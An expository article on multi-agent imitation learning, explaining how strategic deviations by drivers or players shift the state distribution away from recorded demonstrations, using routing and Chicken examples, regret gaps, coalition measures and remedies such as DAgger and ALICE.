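# Strategic deviations by other agents as a source of distribution shift for policies learned from demonstrations

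## Learning from demonstrations among agents with their own interests

In imitation learning, a program learns how to act from records of someone else's behaviour. Most of the theory deals with a single actor, with no other actors pursuing their own aims. Roads, markets and games involve several actors, any of whom may deviate from the expected behaviour because they benefit from doing so. The program can then face situations that its records never covered. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) develops this problem through the example of a navigation service.

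Suppose a company runs an app that recommends routes to drivers, and wants to train a new version on the old version's past recommendations. The *state* of the roads is where every car is and which streets are jammed at a given moment. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. The old version is the *expert*, meaning only that the company wants to preserve its behaviour. A *demonstration* is one recorded run, a sequence of states together with what the expert did in each. The *learner* is the new policy, which the company trains on the demonstrations to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

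The app recommends an action to each driver but cannot enforce it, which makes it a *mediator*. The recommendations are private, so no driver sees what the app tells the others. Some drivers always follow their recommendation. Others will take a bridge to save time, even when the app sends them the long way round to keep it clear. Tang and colleagues call these drivers strategic.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "mediator" in a stronger sense, to mean a party that acts on behalf of every agent that opts in, so an agent that has opted in can no longer deviate. The navigation app is a weaker kind of mediator that only makes recommendations.

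*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) studies a case where the learner is not a mediator, and each agent instead gets its own learned policy and acts on it independently, as several self-driving cars might. The expert is then the group's joint behaviour, and problems arise when one agent deviates from it.

### Markov games

The usual model for both cases is the *Markov game*. It consists of:

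- a set of states S, and a distribution ν₀ that supplies the first state;
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, so that a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₘ) holds one action from each of the m agents;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function rᵢ(s, a) for each agent, usually with values between −1 and 1;
- a horizon H, the number of steps in one play.

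All agents choose their actions at the same time, and each receives its own reward. In the road example, the joint action is the set of turns that all the drivers take, and a driver's reward might be the negative of their travel time in minutes. The game is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and the joint action.

Some authors let the game run forever and replace H with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead then counts γᵗ as much as a reward now. The weights sum to 1/(1−γ), so a game with γ = 0.99 behaves roughly like one of 100 steps. With a single agent, the model reduces to the Markov decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning. With two agents whose rewards are exactly opposed, it becomes a zero-sum game, which is the setting for the main results of *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025)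 and *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026).

Now fix a joint policy π and let the agents play the game many times. Let d_h^π(s) be the probability that the game is in state s at step h. The average over the steps is the *state distribution* of π:

d^π(s) = (1/H) · Σ_h d_h^π(s).

The states with d^π(s) > 0 form the *support* of π. The *occupancy measure* adds the actions:

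ρ^π(s, a) = d^π(s) · π(a | s).

If the cars spend a tenth of all steps in a certain jam s, and the policy picks joint action a in half of those steps, then ρ^π(s, a) is 0.05. The discounted version differs only in weighting visits t steps into the play by (1−γ)γᵗ.

Occupancy measures matter because they fix what everyone earns. The expected total reward of agent i, its *value*, is

Jᵢ(π) = H · Σ_{s,a} ρ^π(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a).

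If a learned policy matches the expert's occupancy measure and every agent follows it, each agent gets the same value as under the expert's policy, whatever the rewards are. States outside the support of that measure add nothing to this value.

### Best responses and equilibria

A policy for a single agent is good if it has a high value. When there are several agents, the value of each agent's policy depends on what the others do, and theorists ask whether any agent would want to switch policies. Suppose two drivers, Ana and Ben, each choose between a narrow tunnel and a ring road. The tunnel is quick for one car but jams with two. Traffic from the tunnel has priority where the roads meet again, so a driver on the ring road loses time if the other one comes through the tunnel.

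| Minutes (Ana, Ben) | Ben: tunnel | Ben: ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: tunnel | 40, 40 | 10, 25 |
| Ana: ring road | 25, 10 | 15, 15 |

A *best response* is a policy that gives an agent the most reward, given what all the others do. If Ben takes the ring road, Ana's best response is the tunnel, which takes her 10 minutes instead of 15 on the ring road. If Ben takes the tunnel, her best response is the ring road. In a Markov game, the same idea applies to whole policies. Freihaut and colleagues explain that when the other agents' policies are fixed, the game becomes a single-agent decision problem with those agents as part of the environment. A best response is then an optimal policy for that problem.

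A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of independent policies, each a best response to the rest. It is an equilibrium for Ana to take the tunnel and Ben the ring road, because Ana would lose 5 minutes by switching and Ben would lose 15. The same is true with their routes swapped. If both take the ring road, their total time is the lowest of the four outcomes (30 minutes), but this is not an equilibrium because either could save 5 minutes by switching to the tunnel.

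The concept of *correlated equilibrium*, due to the game theorist Robert Aumann, uses a mediator that draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying, given its own instruction and assuming that the others obey. For example, the app might choose with equal probability among three outcomes: both drivers on the ring road, only Ana in the tunnel, or only Ben in the tunnel. If the app sends Ana to the tunnel, she knows that Ben is on the ring road, so she obeys. If it sends her to the ring road, Ben is equally likely to be on either road. Obeying then takes her 20 minutes on average, while the tunnel would take 25, so she obeys. Each driver averages under 17 minutes. The arrangement depends on privacy, because Ana would take the tunnel if she saw that Ben had also been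 sent to the ring road.

With thousands of drivers the condition takes a simpler form, because one car more or less does not change the traffic. Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, study competing navigation platforms and call a platform's recommendations ε-obedient if, for every route r that it recommends and every alternative q,

E[C_r(f) − C_q(f) | the app recommends r] ≤ ε,

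where f is the traffic on all routes and C the travel time. At ε = 0 no driver expects to save anything by disobeying. A positive ε stands for drivers who do not bother about small savings. Wang and Anastasopoulos also point to where the temptation comes from: the platform minimises the total travel time of its users, each user cares about one trip, and a route that helps the total can leave the person on it worse off.

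Evidence on whether people obey such recommendations is limited. Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, note that almost all earlier experiments used games with two players and two actions. They had 33 students each make 100 route choices with obedient recommendations on the screen, and by the end the students nearly always followed them. But the experimenters had told the students to follow the recommendations in proportion to a rating on the screen, and paid a bonus for choosing as earlier participants had. The result is therefore weak evidence about drivers who get no such instructions or bonus.

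Theoretical work on imitation usually assumes that the expert's play is an equilibrium. Bergerault and colleagues, for instance, take their demonstrations from a Nash equilibrium. The assumption is natural because it means that the expert was worth copying even among selfish agents. It also means that no agent had a reason to depart from the expert's plan during the demonstrations. To test whether the learned policy keeps this property, researchers usually measure regret, the most that any single agent could gain by deviating.

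### Why learn from records

The company needs an expert because it does not know every driver's reward function. If it did, it could in principle compute a good set of recommendations itself. Drivers trade travel time against distance, hills, safety, scenery and road condition, and Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) observe in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* that these preferences show only in the routes people take. Writing rewards by hand gets harder with more agents because, as Freihaut and colleagues argue, the designer has to specify several objectives that may conflict. Records of competent behaviour, by contrast, are often already available.

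When agents' rewards are unknown, a mediator can learn their preferences by experiment instead of from demonstrations. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), the mediator offers payments, makes recommendations, and observes only the final outcome of each play. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of 1/ε² plays to learn the relevant differences in utility to within ε. This method requires live agents and a budget for payments, so a company that already has ten years of logs may prefer to learn from the logs.

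The simplest way to use them is *behaviour cloning*: supervised learning with the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as the right answers. When the number of states is small, the method amounts to counting. Let N(s) be the number of times that state s occurs in the data and N(s, a) the number of times that the expert chose a there. Freihaut and colleagues give the solution as

π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s) if N(s) > 0, and 1/|A| otherwise,

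where |A| is the number of actions. If the old app faced a certain state 200 times and sent a driver left 150 times, the clone sends that driver left with probability 0.75. In a state that never occurs in the data, the clone picks at random. A neural network would produce some less arbitrary-looking answer there, by generalising from states it treats as similar, but no record exists to check that answer against. For a mediator, Tang and colleagues clone the joint action as a whole. When agents act independently, one can clone each agent's policy separately.

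*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour and trains a policy to do well under that reward. Training typically involves running the policy in the environment or a simulator and observing which states it reaches. Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, so the method needs a principle for choosing among them.

Barnes and colleagues applied the second method at scale in Google Maps, treating road segments as states and turns as actions. Their model had about 200 million states and was trained on 110 million trips. The learned reward reproduced a driver's exact route on 49.6 per cent of driving trips worldwide, compared with 42.8 per cent for predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. However, the demonstrations were the users' own trips, whereas the imagined company has past recommendations.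 The model also handles one traveller at a time and accounts for everyone else's traffic only through a fixed forecast of travel times. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models that learn route choice from observed trips, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) say that such a model needs an equilibrium model alongside it once travellers affect one another through congestion. Even if the company can predict today's routes well, it can't tell from those predictions what will happen when some drivers change their routes in response to the new app.

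### What the records leave out

The records show only what the expert did while everyone behaved as expected. Suppose the old app always kept through traffic out of a village and drivers complied, so no record contains a queue at the village's one-lane bridge. Under the new app, which learned from these records, a lorry driver cuts through to save time and leaves a queue behind. The old app would have had some recommendation for the other cars in that state, but it never had occasion to give it, so the records don't determine what the new app should recommend. If the old app's recommendation would have left the shortcut slow, but the new app's clears the road ahead of the lorry, the driver gains from a deviation that would not have helped under the old app. Formally, π(a | s) = ρ^π(s, a) / d^π(s) recovers the expert's policy wherever d^π(s) is positive, and is undefined (0/0) elsewhere. More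 records of the same kind do not fill the gap, because they all come from the expert's own occupancy measure, as Viano and colleagues define the setting. The covariate shift familiar from single-agent imitation arises from the learner's own mistakes, whereas here another agent causes the shift because it gains by doing so.

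## What a strategic deviation is and how regret measures it

Let σ(a | s) be the probability that a mediator with policy σ recommends joint action a in state s. Tang and colleagues describe how agent i responds to its own part aᵢ of the recommendation with a map

φᵢ : S × Aᵢ → Aᵢ,

which takes the current state and the recommended action and returns the action that the agent takes. Obedience is the identity map, φᵢ(s, a) = a. The lorry driver who cuts through the village has a map that equals the identity except at one junction, where it turns "stay on the main road" into "turn off". The map applies throughout the play, so it also covers what the driver does in the states that the detour leads to. Write π_σ for the joint policy when everyone obeys, and π_{σ,φᵢ} for the joint policy when agent i uses φᵢ and all the others obey.

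A map is a *strategic deviation* when the agent uses it because the agent earns more that way than by following the recommendation. The same definition applies when agents act on separate learned policies with no mediator, except that the action picked by the agent's own policy replaces the recommendation.

The *deviation class* Φᵢ is the set of maps that the analysis allows agent i to use. It always contains the identity, and the *complete* class contains every map. The complete class grows quickly with the number of states. With three actions, it has 3³ = 27 maps for one state and about 200 trillion for ten. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) describes two much smaller classes for games with a single state. A *fixed* deviation maps every recommendation to the same action. A *switch* deviation replaces one particular recommended action with another and leaves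 the rest unchanged. With three actions, there are three fixed deviations and six switch deviations.

The class of deviations determines which equilibrium the analysis is about. As *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020) sets out, the joint policy is a *coarse* correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by a fixed deviation, and a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by any map. *Axiomatic Approach to Solutions of Games* (2014) explains that the coarse version fits agents who decide what to do before they see their recommendation. Drivers see the route before they decide whether to follow it, so a navigation app needs the stronger version. Ruling out gains from switches is nearly enough to guarantee it. A map changes each recommended action separately, so its gain is the sum of the gains from at most |Aᵢ| switches. If no switch gains more than ε, no map gains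 more than |Aᵢ|ε.

### Value gap, regret and Nash gap

Write σ_E for the expert and σ for the learner. The *value gap* compares what the agents earn when everyone obeys:

ValueGap(σ) = max_i [ Jᵢ(π_{σ_E}) − Jᵢ(π_σ) ].

As a formula, regret (the most that any one agent can gain by deviating) is

R_Φ(σ) = max_i max_{φᵢ ∈ Φᵢ} [ Jᵢ(π_{σ,φᵢ}) − Jᵢ(π_σ) ].

It cannot be negative, because the identity map gains exactly 0. For the complete class, a mediator with regret of at most ε induces an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium. The *regret gap* is the learner's regret minus the expert's,

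R_Φ(σ) − R_Φ(σ_E).

Each regret is a separate maximum over agents, so the driver with the most to gain may not be the same under the new app as under the old one.

The *Nash gap* is for agents who choose their actions independently. Bergerault and colleagues define it for any number of players as

NashGap(π) = max_i [ max_{πᵢ′} Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(π) ],

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except i, and the inner maximum is what a best response earns. When actions are independent, an agent's own recommendation tells it nothing about the others. The best map is then no better than a best response, and the Nash gap equals the regret for the complete class.

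For two-player zero-sum games, it is common to add the two players' gains instead of taking the larger. If the first player earns J and the second −J, the J(π) terms cancel and the sum is

max_{π₁′} J(π₁′, π₂) − min_{π₂′} J(π₁, π₂′).

The sum is at least the larger gain and at most twice it. Both forms are therefore zero at the same policies, and a bound on one converts to a bound on the other with a factor of at most 2.

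With rewards between −1 and 1, these differences in value are at most 2H, or 2/(1−γ) in the discounted version. Regret that grows linearly in H is therefore the worst possible, up to a constant factor.

### Higher value, higher regret

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve.

| Payoffs (first, second) | Second dares | Second swerves |
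|---|---|---|
| First dares | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| First swerves | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Ana and Ben's choice between the tunnel and the ring road has the same structure, with minutes in place of payoffs. Suppose the expert does what their app did and picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3. Each driver's value is (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5. Now suppose that a learner always tells both to swerve, which gives each a value of 6. With two actions and one state there are only four maps, so it is easy to write down what a driver earns by using each while the other driver obeys:

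| The driver's map | Under the expert | Under the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 5 | 6 |
| Always dare | 4.67 | 7 |
| Always swerve | 4.67 | 6 |
| Do the opposite of the recommendation | 4.33 | 7 |

Under the expert, every disobedient map earns less than 5, so the regret is 0. Under the learner, a driver who dares earns 7 instead of 6, so the regret is 1. The value gap is 5 − 6 = −1, which favours the learner, while the regret gap is 1 − 0 = 1, which favours the expert. A company that looked only at value would choose the learner. Once one driver worked out that the other would always swerve, that driver would dare and the obedient driver would get 2. If both worked it out, both would dare and they would crash.

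Chicken has one state and lasts one step, so its state distribution cannot shift. The learner's regret comes entirely from recommending the wrong actions in a recorded state. A deviation shifts the distribution only when the game continues afterwards and the changed action leads to a new state. In such games, a learner can match the expert in every recorded state, and therefore achieve the same value under any rewards, but still have large regret.

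### Regret as an objective for imitation

Judging an imitator by its regret goes back to the first version of *Computational Rationalization*, which Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell released in 2011. The paper studies one-shot games, in which everyone acts once and the game ends. The learner sees the players' joint actions but doesn't know their preferences. It knows which features matter to them, such as travel time, distance and the number of intersections, and assumes that each player's utility is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights w. *Computational Rationalization* requires the learner's regret to be no higher than the expert's *for every possible w*. If this condition holds and the players were at an ε-equilibrium under their true weights, the learned behaviour is an ε-equilibrium too. If it fails, the learner has more regret than the expert under some weights, and those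 could be the true weights.

No one can check infinitely many weight vectors one at a time, but a finite set of linear conditions does the same work. Let r_f(σ) be the average change in features that deviation f brings its user, so that the gain from f is the inner product of r_f(σ) and w. The learner has to satisfy, for each f,

r_f(σ) = Σ_g η_f(g) · r_g(σ_E),

where the η_f(g) are non-negative weights that sum to 1. Take the inner product of both sides with any w. The gain from f against the learner is then a weighted average of gains against the expert, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them, which is the expert's regret. Usually many distributions satisfy the conditions, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to the least beyond the conditions.

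The records are enough for this in a one-shot game. If Ana took the tunnel while Ben took the ring road, we can work out what Ana's travel time and distance would have been on the ring road. In a Markov game, what she would have earned also depends on the recommendations everyone would have received afterwards, in states that may never have occurred. In 2024, Tang and colleagues studied the properties of the regret gap in Markov games and proposed algorithms to reduce it. They credit Waugh and colleagues with the regret gap and mention one earlier paper that briefly considered it in Markov games.

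With a single agent, the new objective changes nothing. A deviation then amounts to choosing another policy, the best one earns the optimal value J\*, and J\* cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other:

[J\* − J(σ)] − [J\* − J(σ_E)] = J(σ_E) − J(σ).

With a single agent, the regret gap equals the value gap because the optimal value J\* is the same under the expert and the learner, so it cancels. With several agents the two gaps can differ, because the most a deviator can earn depends on what the mediator tells everyone else. In Chicken, a driver can earn at most 5 under the expert and 7 under the learner, so there is no common J\* to cancel.

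Theorem 4.1 of Tang and colleagues shows that equal regret implies equal value if regret is measured over the complete deviation class and is equal under every reward function. For each state s and joint action a, the proof uses a test reward that gives every agent −1 when a occurs in s and 0 otherwise. An obedient agent then earns −H·ρ(s, a), where ρ is the occupancy measure. Any agent can raise this to 0 by never playing its part of a in s, so the regret is H·ρ(s, a). If the learner and the expert have the same regret under all these test rewards, they have the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same value under any reward. In the Chicken example their regrets differ under the test reward that gives −1 when both agents swerve and 0 otherwise, with a regret of 1 for the learner and 1/3 for the expert.

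Theorem 4.2 shows that equal regret under the true reward alone does not guarantee equal value. The example is a one-shot game in which two agents earn 1 each if both choose the first action, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Both matching choices are equilibria with regret 0, so an expert that recommends the second action and a learner that recommends the first have a regret gap of 0 but a value gap of 1. Waugh and colleagues recognized that a game can have infinitely many correlated equilibria, some much better for the players than others, and that low regret does not identify the one in the demonstrations. They suggest also requiring each player's expected features to match the expert's, which preserves value as well.

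**Why a small regret gap preserves an equilibrium.** Theorem 4.4 takes one line. If the expert's regret is at most δ₁ and the regret gap is at most δ₂, then

R_Φ(σ) = R_Φ(σ_E) + [ R_Φ(σ) − R_Φ(σ_E) ] ≤ δ₁ + δ₂,

so the learner induces a (δ₁ + δ₂)-approximate correlated equilibrium. The guarantee is only as good as the expert. If some drivers could already save ten minutes by ignoring the old app, a new app with a regret gap of 0 may leave them the same ten minutes.

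### Departures that earn the deviator nothing

A driver who misses a turn because she is looking at her phone has not made a strategic deviation. Some map in the complete class describes what she did, but she lost time, so that map does not affect the maximum in the regret formula. The traffic she causes can still be as unfamiliar to the learner as the queue behind the lorry.

A saboteur deviates deliberately to harm others. Suppose one driver in Chicken always dares, whatever the expert recommends. He earns 4.67 instead of 5, while the obedient driver's payoff drops from 5 to 1.33. The expert's regret is still 0, because regret counts only what deviators gain, so the obedient driver's loss doesn't affect it.

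A deviation can harm other agents without benefiting the deviator, as a bargaining example in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) shows. If all the agents stay at the table, each gets 2. If any leave, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get 0. Nobody gains by leaving, alone or with others, but a single departure reduces the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0. Halpern calls a joint strategy *t-immune* if no player who follows it is worse off when up to t others deviate in any way, so the bargaining equilibrium is not even 1-immune. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) relaxes this condition by allowing the players who follow the strategy to lose up to an amount r. For one deviator, the smallest such r is 3.67 for the Chicken expert and 4 for the learner, so the two policies are about equally easy to sabotage even though their regret differs clearly.

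Whether a saboteur gains anything depends on whose reward function one uses. Halpern points out that behaviour which looks irrational may come from utilities that nobody expected. People shared files on the Gnutella network even though doing so was some burden to them and brought no obvious benefit, perhaps because they enjoyed being the ones who supplied the music. Similarly, a driver who enjoys causing jams is deviating strategically under his own reward function, though not under one that counts only travel time. Requiring low regret under every reward function therefore partly covers him, because he can gain no more by deviating against the learner than the most that any agent with such tastes could have gained against the expert. The learner may still be easy to sabotage if the expert was.

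An agent that is still exploring is harder to classify. It tries actions to find out what they earn, so any particular departure may lose it reward, and its map changes as it learns. Regret is more useful for predicting where the exploration ends than what happens on the way. Under the Chicken learner, a driver who tries daring gets 7 instead of 6 every time and so has reason to continue. Under the expert, a driver who dares when told to swerve gets 7 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 3.5, against 4 for obeying. With enough trials the driver goes back to obeying, but a lucky first attempt could mislead them for a while. Waugh and colleagues mention simple learning rules that lead to correlated play in repeated games when each player uses them independently. These results are about long-run play, and the early trials can still take the learner into unfamiliar states.

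### Coalitions and multiple accounts

Regret accounts for only one deviator at a time. In another of Halpern's examples, every player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. In every other case, everyone gets 0. When all choose 0, a player who switches alone loses 1, so the regret is 0. But if any two players switch together, they gain 1 each and the others lose 1 each.

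To cover joint deviations, one can replace the map for one agent with a map for a coalition C, from the actions recommended to all its members to the actions they take. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) uses randomised maps of this kind to define a *strong correlated equilibrium*, in which every joint deviation by any coalition leaves at least one member no better off. Coalition members can pool what the mediator told them, which undermines the privacy that a correlated equilibrium relies on.

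Strong equilibria often do not exist. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player who ever cooperates can gain by defecting instead, and if both always defect, the pair can gain by cooperating. So no joint strategy withstands deviations by single players and by the pair, even with a mediator.

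A weaker requirement is that an equilibrium be *coalition-proof*, a concept that *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) attributes to Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston. It excludes agreements that would not last by counting a joint deviation only if it benefits every member of the coalition and is itself coalition-proof. Mutual defection is coalition-proof because a pact to cooperate would end as soon as either player defected from it. But Liu and colleagues prove that some three-player games have no coalition-proof equilibrium either, even with correlated strategies.

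Both concepts also fail to cover the case where one person controls many accounts. For example, a haulier might give each van its own login. Suppose a joint detour saves one van 20 minutes and delays another by 5. Because the second van loses time, the detour does not rule out a strong or a coalition-proof equilibrium, even though the haulier saves 15 minutes overall. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) considers a stricter condition for coalitions under one player's control, *strong k-resilience*, which requires that no coalition of up to k players can deviate in a way that benefits even one member. This rules out the haulier's detour. It also rules out detours that save one van 5 minutes and delay another by 20, which the haulier would not want to make.

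The measure that Liu and colleagues propose fits the haulier better, because they assume that members can share out their gains. Their *coalition exploitability* is the highest average gain per member:

max_C max_{b_C} (1/|C|) · Σ_{i∈C} E_{a∼σ} [ uᵢ(b_C, a₋_C) − uᵢ(a) ],

where uᵢ is the payoff of player i, b_C is a joint action for the coalition, and a₋_C is what the mediator recommends to everyone else. In Chicken it changes the ranking. Against the expert, two drivers who agree to swerve get 6 each instead of 5, an average gain of 1. Against the learner, the pair has nothing to gain, but either driver alone gains 1 by daring. Both policies have a coalition exploitability of 1, although their regrets are 0 and 1.

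This number may be impossible to reduce to zero, so Liu and colleagues look for the joint strategy that minimizes it. Such a strategy always exists, but finding it is NP-hard in the number of players, even if players may only deviate alone. For imitation, the one-line argument behind Theorem 4.4 still works with coalition exploitability in place of regret, but a small gap in ordinary regret does not imply a small gap in coalition exploitability.

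*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* remarks that large coalitions are hard to coordinate, so one could limit the problem by considering only small ones. That is reasonable for separate drivers, but one person who runs a thousand accounts can coordinate them without anyone else's cooperation.

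## How strategic deviations differ from other kinds of distribution shift

Tang and colleagues describe strategic deviations as "yet another source of covariate shift". *Covariate shift* has an exact meaning in statistics. The inputs that a model meets in use come up with different frequencies than in training, but the right answer for each input stays the same. If p(x) is the distribution of inputs in training, q(x) their distribution in use, and P(y | x) the distribution of right answers, then the data follow

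p(x) · P(y | x) in training and q(x) · P(y | x) in use, with q ≠ p.

In imitation learning, the input x is the state and the right answer y is the action the expert would recommend. The training data follow d^{π_{σ_E}}(s) · σ_E(a | s). When agent i uses a deviation φᵢ against the learner, the state distribution becomes d^{π_{σ,φᵢ}}(s), but the expert's recommendations σ_E(a | s) stay the same. A change in P(y | x) itself is a different problem, usually called concept shift.

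The classic remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the data. Suppose a certain jam fills 1 per cent of the recorded steps but will fill 5 per cent of the steps in use. Counting every recorded jam five times, and every other step 95/99 times, turns the average error on the records into the average error in use. In general,

Σ_s q(s) · error(s) = Σ_s p(s) · [q(s)/p(s)] · error(s),

provided that p(s) > 0 wherever q(s) > 0. For the queue at the village bridge p(s) is zero, and no weight can make up for records that don't exist. The shift still fits the definition, because the old app would have given some answer there.

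### The learner's own mistakes

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns to stop at a yellow light. A human driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the learner comes to predict the next action from the previous one. This works well on recorded drives. On the road, however, once the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking because it was already braking, and it ends up in situations that the human driver never produced.

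Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this compounding error can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the expert's states. The chance that it leaves the expert's path within H steps is at most Hε. After that it may be in states the demonstrations don't cover, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs at most H in total. The learner's expected cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most Hε · H = H²ε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 10, whereas 100 unrelated predictions with the same error rate would contain 0.1 mistakes on average.

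The worst case is plausible. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which each item of a sequence depends on the one before. The learner sees the correct previous item in training but its own previous answer in use, so one slip makes all the later answers wrong until a second slip cancels it. For the same H and ε, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

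Because H² multiplies ε, the product is zero whenever ε is zero. A learner that makes no mistakes in the states the expert visits stays in those states unless another agent pushes it out.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developers first train a learner on the demonstrations. They then run it, ask the expert what it would do in each state the learner reaches, add the answers to the data, and train a new learner on everything collected so far. They repeat this process and keep the version that does best in validation. In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions itself to avoid wasting queries on states that a better learner would never reach.

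DAgger keeps the error low in the states the learner itself visits, rather than those the expert visits. If the learner errs in those states with probability ε, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, then the excess cost is at most uHε. The bound u is small if the expert can recover quickly, but it can be as large as H, in which case the guarantee is no better than the one for behaviour cloning. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods in the video games Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros.

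The states DAgger collects depend on how other drivers behave during training. If every driver follows the learner's recommendations, no queue forms at the village bridge, so DAgger collects no expert labels for that situation. BLADES, the multi-agent extension by Tang and colleagues, therefore also runs the learner under each possible deviation.

Few experts are willing to answer questions in every round of training, so Spencer and colleagues asked when recorded demonstrations and a simulator are enough. In their Easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and enough data drives ε to zero. In the Hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert exactly and reaches states that the expert never visits. Without an expert to ask, an error of order H²ε is then unavoidable in the worst case. In the Goldilocks regime, which lies between these two, the learner still cannot represent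 the expert, but the expert visits every state often enough that the ratio of the learner's state distribution to the expert's never exceeds some finite C. Behaviour cloning then has an excess cost of at most the smaller of HCuε and H²ε.

For the Goldilocks regime they propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). It runs the learner in the simulator, estimates how much more often the learner reaches each state than the expert did, and weights the recorded states by this ratio, as in the example of the jam. Retraining changes which states the learner reaches, so the developers have to re-estimate the ratios and retrain until the policy and the weights stop changing. If the weighted training error is ε and the error in the ratios is γ, the excess cost is at most Hu(ε + γ), without the factor C. Tang and colleagues extend ALICE to many agents as MALICE, with ratios that take each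 possible deviation into account.

The support for ALICE in that paper is mostly theoretical, because ALICE had little room to improve on cloning in the standard benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations of a simulated walking task, for example, plain cloning scored 5349 on average and the expert scored 5496. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks belong to the Easy regime and are a poor guide to robotics.

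Inverse reinforcement learning lets the learner practise in the environment without asking the expert further questions. This is an advantage when all agents obey. Tang and colleagues bound the value gap by a term of order εH for joint inverse reinforcement learning, compared with εH² for joint behavioural cloning. The advantage disappears for the regret gap, where both methods get bounds of the same order even if the expert visits every state. Practice can show the learner what happens after an agent deviates, but not what the expert would then have told the other agents to do.

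### How the quadratic bound has changed

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how the loss depends on the number n of demonstrations. They analysed cloning with the *log loss*, which selects the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. (The clone that counts actions in each state does exactly this.) Suppose that the expert is deterministic, that it belongs to a finite set Π of candidate policies, and that the total reward in one play lies between 0 and R. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's value falls short of the expert's by at most

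8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, R equals H, so the loss grows linearly in H instead of quadratically. The growth is linear only if log|Π| doesn't grow with H, which is typical when the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H and the loss grows quadratically again.

The older argument adds up the chances of a mistake at each of H steps. Foster, Block and Misra improve on this by bounding the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a play, and their bound does not grow with H. For a deterministic expert, this chance is the same whether one follows the learner or the expert, because their paths coincide up to the first disagreement. A bound measured on the expert's states therefore also holds on the learner's. They show that, under these conditions, no method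 that queries the expert can improve on log-loss cloning for every set of policies.

Experts that randomise are harder to copy. Foster and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the learner needs on the order of H² demonstrations to reach a given accuracy, with or without queries. The number falls to order H if no single action changes the expert's expected total reward by more than a constant. A mediator often has to randomise to sustain a correlated equilibrium, as Ana and Ben's app did, so the result for deterministic experts does not apply to such mediators.

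Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. The loss did not rise with the horizon in Walker2d or in the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards rescaled so that longer episodes did not count for more. It did rise in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also require a more complex expert.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when these conditions fail because the learner cannot represent the expert. The squared distance between the learner's distribution of plays and the expert's can then be about H times that of the best policy available to the learner. Any method that trains on a sum of per-step losses faces this factor. Unlimited computation could avoid it, but the paper proves that for a simple class of models, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no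 efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on H altogether.

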